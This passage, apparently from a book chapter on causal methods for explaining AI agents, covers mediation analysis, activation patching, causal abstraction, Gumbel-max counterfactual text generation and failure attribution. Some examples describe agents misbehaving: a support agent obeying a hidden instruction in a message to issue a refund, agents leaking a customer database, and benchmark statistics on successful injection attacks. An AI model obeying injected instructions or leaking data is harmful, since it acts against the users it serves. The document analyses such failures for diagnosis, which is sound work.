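- No agent gets the reward behind a closed door without the key.
- Nothing except the door affects both whether the agent picks up the key and whether it gets the reward.

The third assumption would fail if, for example, a key in an awkward corner made the agent more likely both to skip the key and to run out of time. The paper's own calculation also depends on this assumption.

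An agent A without the key succeeds in 0.497 of all runs. If it never succeeds behind a closed door, it must succeed in 2 × 0.497 = 0.994 of the runs with an open one. The rates with the key then follow from the first two rows of the table:

| Agent A's success rate | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Door closed | 0.962 | 0 |

Closing the door raises the probability that agent A picks up the key by 0.998 − 0.513 = 0.485. How much this matters depends on the door:

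with the door held open: 0.485 × (0.996 − 0.994) ≈ 0.001

with the door held closed: 0.485 × (0.962 − 0) ≈ 0.467

The published 0.234 is the average of the two and describes neither situation. If closed doors became more common, say nine in ten, the same formula would give 0.42, although the agent's behaviour in each kind of room would not have changed.

The formal definitions keep these cases apart:

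| Effect of closing the door on agent A's success rate | |
|---|---|
| Total | −0.035 |
| Controlled direct, with the key | −0.034 |
| Controlled direct, without the key | −0.994 |
| Natural direct | −0.502 |
| Natural indirect | +0.001 |

If agent A treated the key as it does when the door is open, closing the door would reduce its rewards by half. This is the natural direct effect, −0.502. The agent avoids nearly all of this loss by picking up the key more often, which adds 0.467 when the door is closed. The total effect is therefore −0.502 + 0.467 = −0.035. The natural indirect effect is almost zero because it is measured with the door open, when the key is useless. An analyst who reported only the natural indirect effect would conclude that the path through the key hardly matters.

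### A success rate that may come from one run

Agent B's success rate of 0.334 without the key is strangely low. On the same assumptions, it succeeds in only 0.67 of the runs with an open door, where it doesn't need the key. Perhaps keeping the agent from the key disrupts its behavior. The researchers trained it only with the door closed, so it had never reached a reward without first fetching the key. The low rate would then reflect the unfamiliar situation as well as the value of the key.

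The number of runs suggests another explanation. As in the earlier experiments, a flat prior adds one imaginary run for each outcome. Agent B's 0.998 is 501/502, the highest possible estimate from 500 runs, and its 0.996 is 500/502. So it picked up the key in every run with a closed door and left it in one run with an open door. If that run ended in success, the estimate for leaving the key with an open door is (1 + 1) / (1 + 2) = 0.667. With a closed door, the agent never left the key, so the researchers would have had to force it to. If all 500 forced runs failed, the estimate is 1/502 = 0.002. The average of 0.667 and 0.002 is 0.334.

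The same guess also reproduces the paper's estimated success rate of 0.445 for agent B in runs where it happened not to pick up the key. The door is estimated to be open in two-thirds of these runs and closed in one-third, and 2/3 × 0.667 + 1/3 × 0.002 = 0.445.

So the 0.334 probably comes from one successful run and two imaginary ones, and is very weak evidence that agent B was disrupted. Hiding the key in a few hundred runs where the door is open would show whether it was.

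### Longer paths

With several mediators, even holding variables at their natural values may not isolate a path. Suppose X affects Y along X → Z → W → Y, but there are also arrows from X to W and from Z to Y. Both Z and W must change to carry the effect along this path, so the analyst can't hold either fixed. Pearl instead isolates the *path-specific effect* by giving each equation its own inputs. The equation for W uses the new value of Z, while the equation for Y uses the old one.

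An analyst cannot calculate this effect from ordinary data, even without hidden common causes. But she can compute it directly in a program whose equations she can edit, such as a neural network, by passing one value of Z to one function and a different value to another.

### Mediation inside a network

The experiments so far needed only the agent's inputs and outputs. An analyst who also has the network's weights has a complete structural causal model of how it computes its output. Each neuron's value, or *activation*, is a known function of activations in earlier layers, and the analyst can set any activation. The model has no hidden confounders, but it may have billions of variables, and knowing all the equations doesn't show which ones matter for a given choice.

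*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. This change in the ratio is the total effect of the word.

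To find a neuron's natural indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the sentence but set the neuron to its value from the "man" sentence. For the natural direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the neuron at its "nurse" value. Copying an activation from one run into another is now called *activation patching*.

They also patched *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Their test sentences included "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", where the continuation "was caring" fits the nurse and "was screaming" fits the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" affected which continuation the model favoured. In the smallest standard GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as large an effect as patching all of them. The first six of the ten were in two neighbouring layers, and a randomly initialised network had no such pattern.

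The direct and indirect effects in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect, which surprised Vig and colleagues because the network isn't linear. In the room with the key, the direct and indirect effects add up to −0.501, but the total effect is −0.035. An analyst can't assume that the two effects will add up to the total, and should measure both.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes whether a component is *necessary* for a behaviour from whether it is *sufficient*. Analysts test necessity by removing the component, and sufficiency by patching it into a run that lacks the relevant information. If two heads carry the same information and the network needs only one of them, removing either one alone won't change the answer, but patching in either one may. An analyst who only removed heads one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither was involved.

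### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can show that part of a network matters without showing what that part represents. To learn what it represents, the analyst needs a hypothesis about the algorithm the network uses. She can then test whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing its supposed counterpart in the network.

Take a tiny made-up network that adds three numbers a, b and c. The hypothesis is that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The network has two hidden neurons:

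- h₁ = a + b + 2c
- h₂ = 2a + 2b − c
- output = (3h₁ + h₂) / 5

The analyst runs it on a *base* input and a *source* input:

| Input | S | c | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Source: 4, 5, 7 | 9 | 7 | 23 | 11 | 16 |

In the algorithm, replacing the base's S with the source's gives 9 + 3 = 12. This is an *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it takes for another input. To find the matching intervention in the network, the analyst could first try copying a single neuron's value. Copying h₁ gives (3 × 23 + 3) / 5 = 14.4, and copying h₂ gives (3 × 9 + 11) / 5 = 7.6. Neither is 12, so neither neuron holds S.

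But the combination (h₁ + 2h₂) / 5 always equals S, and (2h₁ − h₂) / 5 always equals c. If she sets the first combination to 9 and keeps the second at 3, both neurons become 15, and the output is (3 × 15 + 15) / 5 = 12. The network does have a counterpart of S, spread over both neurons. *PLOT* (2026) defines *interchange intervention accuracy* as the share of input pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree in this way.

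The test can also rule out an algorithm. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that the network first computes b + c and then adds a. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 put the hidden neurons in the same state, although b + c is 5 for one and 4 for the other. The hidden layer has therefore lost the information this algorithm needs.

In a real network, the analyst doesn't know the right combination of neurons in advance, so *distributed alignment search* learns one. It freezes the network's weights and trains a rotation of the hidden layer, using the algorithm's answer after each swap as the correct label. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The hypothesised algorithm compares the objects within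 each pair and then compares the two results. Researchers could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons until they rotated the hidden layer.

### Causal abstraction

The general theory behind this test, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops for neural networks, uses two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the detailed system into values of the high-level variables. The other, ω, turns an intervention i on the detailed system into an intervention on the high-level model. The high-level model is a *causal abstraction* of the system if

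τ(result of i in the detailed system) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model

for every intervention that ω covers. Intervening and then translating must give the same answer as translating and then intervening.

The test also applies outside networks. Total cholesterol passes if two drugs that set it to the same level lead to the same risk of heart disease. If the risks differ, it fails, because both drugs translate into the same high-level intervention and no high-level model can match both results. An analyst can test a coarse feature of a rollout in the same way, by setting it with several methods and checking that the results agree.

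### Activations that the network never produces

An interchange intervention can combine values from real inputs into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a network's normal states fill a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and two of those states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

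Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that exhaustively patching individual coordinates produces such states for almost any shape except an axis-aligned box. They also find these states in practice with three common methods, including distributed alignment search. The problem of untypical responses therefore also arises inside the network.

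A state outside the normal range may be harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers. But it can activate a part of the network that is normally inactive, and the output may then match the algorithm's prediction for a reason unrelated to the network's ordinary computation. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a divergence is harmful depends on what the analyst claims. In a language model with seven billion parameters, they reduced the divergence without losing accuracy by adding a penalty for it when training the alignment.

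The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a cruder check. It records the mean and spread of each component's normal activations and flags a patched activation that is more than two standard deviations from the mean. If a flagged patch also accounts for at least a tenth of the original difference in output, the library labels it as possibly spurious. The thresholds are arbitrary, but the warning is useful and takes little computation.

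### When any algorithm fits

The rotation in distributed alignment search is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a restriction almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task. Apart from solving the task, the network has to meet these conditions:

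- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some state of every layer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

Roughly, the second condition lets a sufficiently complicated map recover the whole input from the hidden layer. The map itself can then perform the algorithm's computation, and the third condition guarantees that some hidden state makes the network give the required answer. This argument does not apply to the tiny network above because it violates the second condition, treating 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 alike.

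Even linear maps can be too permissive if a layer discards nothing. Suppose a network's hidden layer copies a, b and c, and the output adds all three at once. The analyst can swap a + b while holding a − b and c fixed, and the output will match the first algorithm's prediction. She can also swap b + c while holding b − c and a fixed, and the output will match the rival algorithm's prediction. Both hypotheses pass perfectly, although the hidden layer computes neither sum.

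Sutter and colleagues tested how far the problem arises in practice, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. Only the larger models had learned the task, but a flexible non-linear map could align the algorithm with models of every size. The interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models.

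A random network contains no information about Juana and Kristi, so the information must have come from training the map. With linear maps, the accuracy followed the model's ability much more closely as training went on, though it sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues call the choice between linear and unrestricted maps a dilemma, because linear maps may miss information that the network stores non-linearly and unrestricted ones can find an algorithm that isn't there. They know of no principled way to choose a level of complexity in between.

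### Replies to the objection

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to old arguments in philosophy that a rock implements every computation. They respond by separating implementation from explanation. If a strange map lets the analyst control the network as the algorithm predicts, they grant that the network implements the algorithm. But an explanation should also predict what the network will do with new inputs, and a map that fits only the inputs used to find it won't.

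An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The non-linear map had low accuracy when they trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. In their other experiments, the maps did work on unseen examples of the same kind, so an ordinary held-out test set is not enough. The test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in a way that shouldn't matter to the algorithm, such as having different names.

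Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that linear maps can pass a stricter test. In one example, a model decides whether a price lies between two numbers, and the analyst changes the currency from dollars to Turkish lira. Variables found with linear maps helped predict whether the model would still answer correctly. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly, although smaller networks do so. Linear maps are therefore a reasonable starting point, but the lack of known cases in large models may also reflect where researchers have looked.

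Another useful control is to run the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If the algorithm fits the random copy equally well, the high score does not come from anything the network learned.

### Newer tests

Several papers from 2026 discuss how little can be learned from a single accuracy figure. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that interchange accuracy uses only the high-level model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and graph. Two algorithms that give the same outputs after the tested swaps therefore get the same score. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), an abstraction also still holds after any invertible relabelling of the network's states, as long as the interventions are relabelled too. So agreement alone doesn't show where in the network a variable is.

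*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) shows where the algorithm fits instead of giving an overall score. It divides the inputs into a region where swaps between pairs give the predicted result and a region where they don't, then looks for what distinguishes the two. An accuracy of 80% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong everywhere, or exactly right for most inputs while the network does something else for the rest. This is also the reason for reporting the pick-up agent's results separately for each quarter of the room.

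*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes a search in two versions of a language model for a variable that corresponds to the carry, the 1 that people carry from one column to the next when adding multi-digit numbers on paper. The researchers used pairs of four-digit problems in which swapping the carry should change exactly one digit of the answer. A distributed alignment search found the best candidate in layer 7 of both versions. On new problems, swapping it produced the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time in one version and 12.5% in the other.

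The scores were also low on the problems used to choose the candidate, at 3.1% and 9.4%, so the search had not memorised its examples. The models may not use a carry at all, or they may store it in another place or in a form that a rotation can't isolate. A more flexible map might find it, but given the results with random networks, trusting a high score from such a map would require much stronger controls.

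## Explaining one decision or one failure

Most of the experiments so far measured how an agent behaves over many runs, but after an accident, people usually want to know about one run. They ask whether the agent would have made the same choice if some detail had been different, and which of its steps led to the failure.

### Infer, change, recompute

With structural equations, an analyst can answer a question about a single case in three steps:

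1. Infer the noise. She works out which values of the noise terms could have produced what she saw, and how probable each of them is.
2. Make the change. She replaces the equation of the variable in question with the new value.
3. Recompute. She keeps the inferred noise and calculates what follows from the change.

A counterfactual uses the inferred noise, whereas an ordinary intervention draws new noise. If a simulator has stored the seed, the analyst can skip inferring the noise and rerun the program with that seed. Déletang and colleagues designed their gated-room experiment for cases where a rerun isn't possible, because the agent acts in the physical world or its owner won't allow one.

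The environment has two identical rooms, each with a red and a green pill. At the start, one of two gates opens at random, and the run ends when the agent picks up a pill. The analyst sees an unknown agent go through the left gate and take the red pill. Would it have taken the red pill if the right gate had opened instead? (The paper's description starts from the right gate and its formula from the left one, but the answer is the same either way.)

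The researchers measured how often the agents they had trained on red or green rewards took each colour, and assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type. The published results imply that each type takes its own colour with probability 0.996, probably once again the highest estimate that the number of runs allowed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the unknown agent loves red is

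(0.5 × 0.996) / (0.5 × 0.996 + 0.5 × 0.004) = 0.996

Opening the other gate doesn't change the agent's type, so the probability of a red pill behind that gate is

0.996 × 0.996 + 0.004 × 0.004 = 0.992

The first product covers the case where the agent prefers red and takes it again. The second covers the case where the agent prefers green, took red by mistake, and would have made the same mistake behind the other gate.

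A single observation is enough here only because the analyst already knows so much about the population the agent came from. Suppose there were a third type, equally common, that picks a colour at random. The observed choice would then leave a probability of 0.664 for a red-loving agent and 0.333 for a random one, and the answer would fall to

0.664 × 0.996 + 0.333 × 0.5 + 0.003 × 0.004 ≈ 0.83

Only the list of agents that might have produced the observed run has changed, not the run itself. Déletang and colleagues accept this limitation, writing that an analyst cannot make meaningful counterfactual claims about an agent without a suitable reference class. Such a class may not exist for a new kind of agent trained in an unknown way.

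### Models that agree on every experiment

Even unlimited experiments don't always settle what would have happened in a particular case. Let X and Y be yes-or-no variables and let U be a fair coin, and compare two models:

- Y = U
- Y = X xor U (Y is 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1)

Whatever value the analyst gives X, Y is 1 half of the time in both models. No experiment that sets X and counts the values of Y can tell them apart. But they disagree about every individual:

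| What happened | Y if X had been different, Y = U | Y if X had been different, Y = X xor U |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0, Y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |
| X = 1, Y = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 1, Y = 1 | 1 | 0 |

If X is a drug and Y is recovery, the drug has no effect on anyone in the first model. In the second, it cures everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevents everyone else from recovering. The two models of the lava agent in the first section differed in the same way, though to a lesser extent.

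Experiments do limit the possible answers. Let p₀ be the probability of Y = 1 when the analyst sets X to 0, and p₁ the probability when she sets it to 1. Among the cases with X = 0 and Y = 1, the share that would also have had Y = 1 under X = 1 lies between

max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) / p₀ and min(p₀, p₁) / p₀

For the fair coin, the range is 0 to 1, so we can't learn anything about individuals from the experiments. In the gated room, the same reasoning gives a range of 0.992 to 1. The published 0.992 comes from drawing new noise for the choice behind the other gate. If the same noise governed both choices, an agent that took red behind one gate would have taken it behind the other, and the answer would be 1.

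The difference is negligible because both types of agent are so predictable. If they took their favourite colour only 70% of the time, new noise would give 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 and shared noise would still give 1. The full range would be 0.4 to 1.

### What a replayed seed shows

A rerun with the stored seed gives a definite answer, but that answer can depend on how the program uses its random numbers. In the earlier example of common random numbers, adding lava changed the agent's draw at the fork from 0.31 to 0.84.

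Even the order in which the program draws two random numbers can change the replayed agent's choice. Suppose the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7 with or without lava, and adding lava makes the program draw a second number, for the lava's drift. If the program draws the agent's number first, the replayed agent still gets 0.31 and goes left. If it draws the lava's number first, the agent gets 0.84 and goes right.

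Over many seeds, the agent goes left in 70% of runs whichever draw comes first, so a programmer could swap the two draws without changing the result of any test that counts the agent's choices. Each replay correctly shows what its own version of the program would have done.

### The Gumbel-max model of a language model

The same problem arises at every token a language model generates. The network outputs only probabilities for the next token, and separate software, the *sampler*, picks the token. To say how a text would have continued if one word had been different, the analyst needs a rule for how the sampler would have picked from the changed probabilities.

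Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a rule called the *Gumbel-max* model. The sampler gives every token in the vocabulary its own random number G and chooses the token with the highest value of

ln(probability of the token) + G, where G = −ln(−ln u) and u is a random number between 0 and 1

Over many draws, each token is chosen as often as its probability requires. The analyst generates the counterfactual text by changing a word and computing the rest with the same values of G. As with restored runs, the seed alone is not enough, so Chatzi and colleagues store the random generator's state for each token.

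This rule is used because it has a property called *counterfactual stability*. Suppose the probabilities of tokens A and B are 0.6 and 0.4, and the sampler picks A. If an edit changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the sampler should still pick A, since A has become more likely. In general, the sampler may switch to another token only if the edit multiplies that token's probability by a larger factor than it multiplies the probability of the token originally picked.

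An ordinary sampler can break this rule. It lays the tokens end to end in a fixed order, draws one number between 0 and 1, and picks the token whose stretch contains it. Suppose a model completes "My favourite colour is" with these made-up probabilities:

| | Purple | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| After the edit | 25% | 60% | 15% |

If the draw is 0.22, the sampler picks blue before the edit, because blue covers 0.20 to 0.60. After the edit, purple covers everything up to 0.25, so the same draw gives purple, even though the edit favoured blue more than purple. This could not happen if blue came first in the list, so the counterfactual would depend on the order of the vocabulary.

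More than one model satisfies the stability rule, however. Suppose the original token was blue, and another edit leaves blue at 40%, raises purple from 20% to 50% and lowers green from 40% to 10%. In the Gumbel-max model, the probability that blue is chosen both before and after the edit is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4) ≈ 0.31, where each rival counts with the larger of its two probabilities. Dividing by the original 0.4 probability of blue shows that the model would have kept blue in 77% of the cases where it was first chosen and switched to purple in the other 23%. A different sampler could keep blue every time and change only some greens to purple, while still matching both sets of probabilities and satisfying the stability rule.

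Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) defend the Gumbel version in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* with an idea from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. In 1927, Thurstone described choosing as adding random noise to each option's score and picking the option with the highest total. If there are more than two options and each gets independent noise from the same distribution, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. This leaves one possible causal model, but only for someone who accepts Thurstone's description, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe accepting it as an appeal to precedent. Chatzi and colleagues cite Martin Haugh and Raghav Singal, who argue that the application determines whether stability is appropriate.

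### Counterfactual texts

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, write a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magic island and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve and continued the story with the same noise. The next lines were identical, but then Maeve wished for her lost love to return, and he did. Because the noise was the same, this difference comes from the name, whereas with new noise it could be due to chance. But one changed word alters the context for all the later ones, so a very small effect of the name can grow into a different ending.

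In a larger test with two models and 2,000 prompts, counterfactual texts generated with the original noise stayed closer to the original texts than those generated with new noise. For Llama, the ordinary sampler also kept the texts closer than new noise did, but not as close as the Gumbel-max sampler, so the choice of sampler measurably affects the counterfactuals.

If nobody recorded the noise, an analyst can infer it from the text, as in the first of the three steps. Ravfogel and colleagues randomly sample values of G under which each word in the text has the highest score. They used this method to examine an edit meant to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. They took 75 sentences that the original model had written about the Louvre in Paris and computed how the edited model would have written them with the same noise. About 55% of the new sentences put the museum in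 Rome, and 45% still put it in Paris. Many also differed in unrelated details, such as what a visitor saw there.

### Dawid's objection

Dawid's complaint that nobody can test such claims applies to some of these methods more than others. Déletang and colleagues acknowledge it for the gated room, where the analyst cannot go back and open the other gate. But if she later gets access to the agent, she can open the right gate a hundred times and count the red pills. This would test what she inferred about the agent's type, though not what the agent would have done on that one occasion.

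Rerunning a language model can show what a particular sampler would have produced only if that sampler wrote the original text and someone recorded the noise. Otherwise, the Gumbel-max counterfactual describes a hypothetical sampler. Counting the model's outputs cannot show that another stable sampler gives a better counterfactual, because any given text has the same probability under both samplers.

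An analyst who only has to decide what to fix can usually avoid the problem by restoring the run, removing the lava, and checking how often the agent then goes straight. The counterfactual matters more for assigning blame, where people want to know, for example, whether a particular patient would have lived.

### Two sufficient causes

Under the usual test for blame, the *but-for* test, an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose a billing agent and a support agent both email a customer database to a stranger. If either agent had not sent its email, the other's email would still have leaked the data, so by the but-for test neither email caused the leak.

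Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a more careful definition of an *actual cause*. In its latest version, a set of actions caused an outcome if:

- the actions and the outcome both happened;
- with different actions, the outcome would not have happened, while the analyst may hold any other variables at the values they actually had;
- no smaller set of the actions passes this test.

The two emails together are then the cause of the leak, and each is part of that cause. (Earlier versions of the definition count each email as a cause by itself.)

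Being allowed to hold other variables fixed matters when one cause pre-empts another. Suppose the support agent would have sent the database only if the billing agent had not. The billing agent sends it, so the support agent does nothing. The billing agent's email again fails the but-for test, because the database would have leaked without it. But the analyst may hold the support agent's inaction fixed, because it actually happened. With that held fixed, removing the billing agent's email prevents the leak, so that email is the cause.

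The same permission can give odd results when agents react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin adds poison only because they saw the bodyguard do this, and the victim survives. If the analyst holds the poison fixed and removes the antidote, the victim dies, so the definition counts the antidote as a cause of the survival, even though nobody would have poisoned the coffee without it.

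Halpern's remedy is to ignore abnormal scenarios, such as one with poison but no antidote. Triantafyllou and colleagues show that this is not always enough, and propose a definition that accounts for what each agent knew when it acted. They tested the older definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel with 12 actions per game. In most games, at least two actions violated one of their conditions under the Halpern-Pearl definition, and at least three did under the but-for test. Correcting the violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility, and the maximum total change ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the method of calculation.

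### Drawing each step again

When a language-model agent fails, an analyst may have dozens of steps to consider. Shah's tool Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, tests them by resampling. It keeps the steps before step k unchanged, draws step k again from the same model, lets the agent continue, and repeats this many times. If the failure becomes much rarer, redoing step k could have prevented it.

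One of Shah's examples is a support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. Suppose that it decides on a refund 30% of the time and always carries out its decision:

| Step drawn again | Runs that end in a refund | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order | 30% | 70 points |
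| Decides to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issues the refund | 100% | 0 |
| Writes the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, although it doesn't influence the decision. Resampling the lookup also redraws every later step at random, including the decision. Every step before a crucial one will therefore show an effect.

Shah deals with this by choosing the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which trying again would still have helped. In the example, that step is the decision.

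A weakness of the rule is that whether an interval excludes zero depends on the number of runs. Suppose the agent backs out 5% of the time when it is about to issue the refund. With 20 runs, the analyst will typically see this once or not at all, and the rule will select the decision. With 200 runs, she will see it about ten times, which is a clear effect, and the rule will select the issuing of the refund instead. A larger experiment would move the blame to a step that hardly matters. Requiring a minimum effect, such as 20 percentage points, would prevent this.

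Resampling also finds nothing if the agent makes the same mistake every time. If it always obeys the hidden instruction, each row of the table will show 100%. The analyst then has to change something instead of resampling it. Shah's tool also lets her force a different action, replace what a software tool returned, edit the conversation so far or switch to another model. Removing the hidden instruction would show that it causes the agent to refund the order.

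### Failures that need two mistakes

Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. Shah tested this with a synthetic model in which each of two steps goes wrong 30% of the time and a third step is irrelevant. In the failed run, both went wrong. Resampling the first step also redraws the second, so the failure rate falls from 100% to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. Resampling only the second reduces it to 30%. The reductions of 91 and 70 percentage points add up to 161, more than the 91 points there are to explain.

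Shapley values, the method for dividing credit among input features, give a total that adds up. The analyst holds different sets of steps at their original bad values and draws the rest again:

| Steps held at their bad values | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9% |
| One of the two | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

Holding a step adds 21 points if it is held first and 70 if the other step is already held, so the average for each step is 45.5 points, or 0.455. From random samples, Shah's program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

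This shows that the calculation works when the right answer is known, but Shah validated the tool only on synthetic models like this one. Real runs have many more steps, and a step can change which later steps exist. It is then unclear what it means to hold a later step at its original value. For example, the agent can't issue the original refund in a run where it never looked up the order.

### Judges that read the transcript

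Having a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step would take much less computation. Who&When, a common test of this, contains 184 failed runs by two multi-agent systems. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), both systems used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shah puts the best accuracy at naming the exact step at about 14%, but that figure comes from the 2025 paper that introduced the benchmark, so it is weak evidence about current models. Finding the step is still harder than finding the agent that made it. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports markedly lower accuracy for steps with every method it compares.

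A judge's score also depends on what the benchmark counts as correct. The label marks the earliest step whose error ultimately caused the failure, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, whereas Shah's rule selects the latest step at which a new attempt would have helped. If an agent misreads a rule at step 4 and has a good chance to notice at step 9, the label would be 4 and Shah's answer would be 9, and both could be right. A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failed runs. Its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed, according to *ReCast* (2026). Those labels rest on an experiment, though inserted errors may differ from those agents make on their own.

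*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does not use labels. It cites a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks, so a high score there doesn't require understanding the failure. In the paper's own test, the judge reads a failed run from a simulated online shop's back office and proposes one replacement action at a step of its choice. The program restores the run to that point, makes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, it also repeats the agent's own action at the same step and lets the agent continue five times. The score is the difference between the two success rates.

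On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and all 13 models failed to repair the same five failures. Forcing a strong model to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points. So current models can often find a useful correction by reading, but someone still has to run it to know whether it works.

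The agents succeeded in only 3.5% of placebo runs while these failures were being selected. Shah's resampling would therefore have found little in most of these failures, whereas a judge can propose an action that the agent would hardly ever have taken. But a correction can succeed without identifying the original mistake. If the agent skipped a policy document at step 5, opening it at step 30 may still let the run succeed.

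Counting labels across many transcripts can also mislead by making a common route of attack look especially dangerous. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents in a safety benchmark and found that 84.9% had reached the agent through an online service's response. That is close to the share of labelled tasks that delivered the attack that way, which was 225 of 266, or 84.6%. After adjustment, the odds ratio between services and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that either route is more dangerous.

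### Other agents' responses and the environment

Once an analyst knows that a different action would have prevented a failure, she may want to know how. In a system with several agents, an action affects both the environment directly and what the other agents do next. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates these two effects.

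The main example is a simulated patient with sepsis, for whom an AI system recommends treatments that a clinician can override. In one run, the clinician accepts a recommendation of mechanical ventilation at step 10, and the treatment eventually fails. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) at that step, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

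To find the part of the effect due to the agents' responses, the researchers keep the original treatment at step 10 but have the clinician and the AI then take the actions they would have taken after the override. The success probability is then 0.374, so the agents' responses account for 45.6% of the total effect of 0.82. The remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, comes from the different treatment's influence on the patient's state. This is Pearl's rule for natural direct and indirect effects, with all the later actions as the mediator.

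Shapley values then divide the 45.6% into 26.5% for the AI's responses and 19.1% for the clinician's own later actions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's responses should receive only 73.5% of the blame, which excludes the AI's 26.5%.

An agent can get a zero share even when it reacted to the change being tested. In another of their experiments, a language model plans deliveries for two simulated robots. The researchers made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the planner responded by sending it to a different destination. The planner still got no credit, because it can affect the environment only through the robots, and the method assigned the whole response to the robot that carried out the new instruction. To find out whether the planner's reaction mattered, an engineer would have to run a separate test in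 which the planner repeats its original instruction.

All these numbers describe a single run, so they depend on an assumption about the noise. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume *noise monotonicity*, which roughly means that the possible outcomes have a fixed order and a larger noise value never leads to a lower outcome. Every system of this kind has a model that satisfies the assumption and reproduces all the system's probabilities, so data on how often each outcome occurs can't refute the assumption. They suggest that future versions could report a range for each effect instead of a single figure.

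## Experiments on language-model agents

A language-model agent works from one long document, its *context*. The context holds its instructions, the emails and files it opens, the results its software tools return and the reasoning it has written so far. In the network of world states, observations, memories and actions, the context does most of the work of the memory. The corridor agent's memory was a list of numbers, but this one is in plain language, so an analyst can read it and rewrite any line:

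```
instructions → reasoning → action → tool result → reasoning → action → ...
```

Each item also has an arrow to everything after it, because the model rereads the whole context before it writes the next word.

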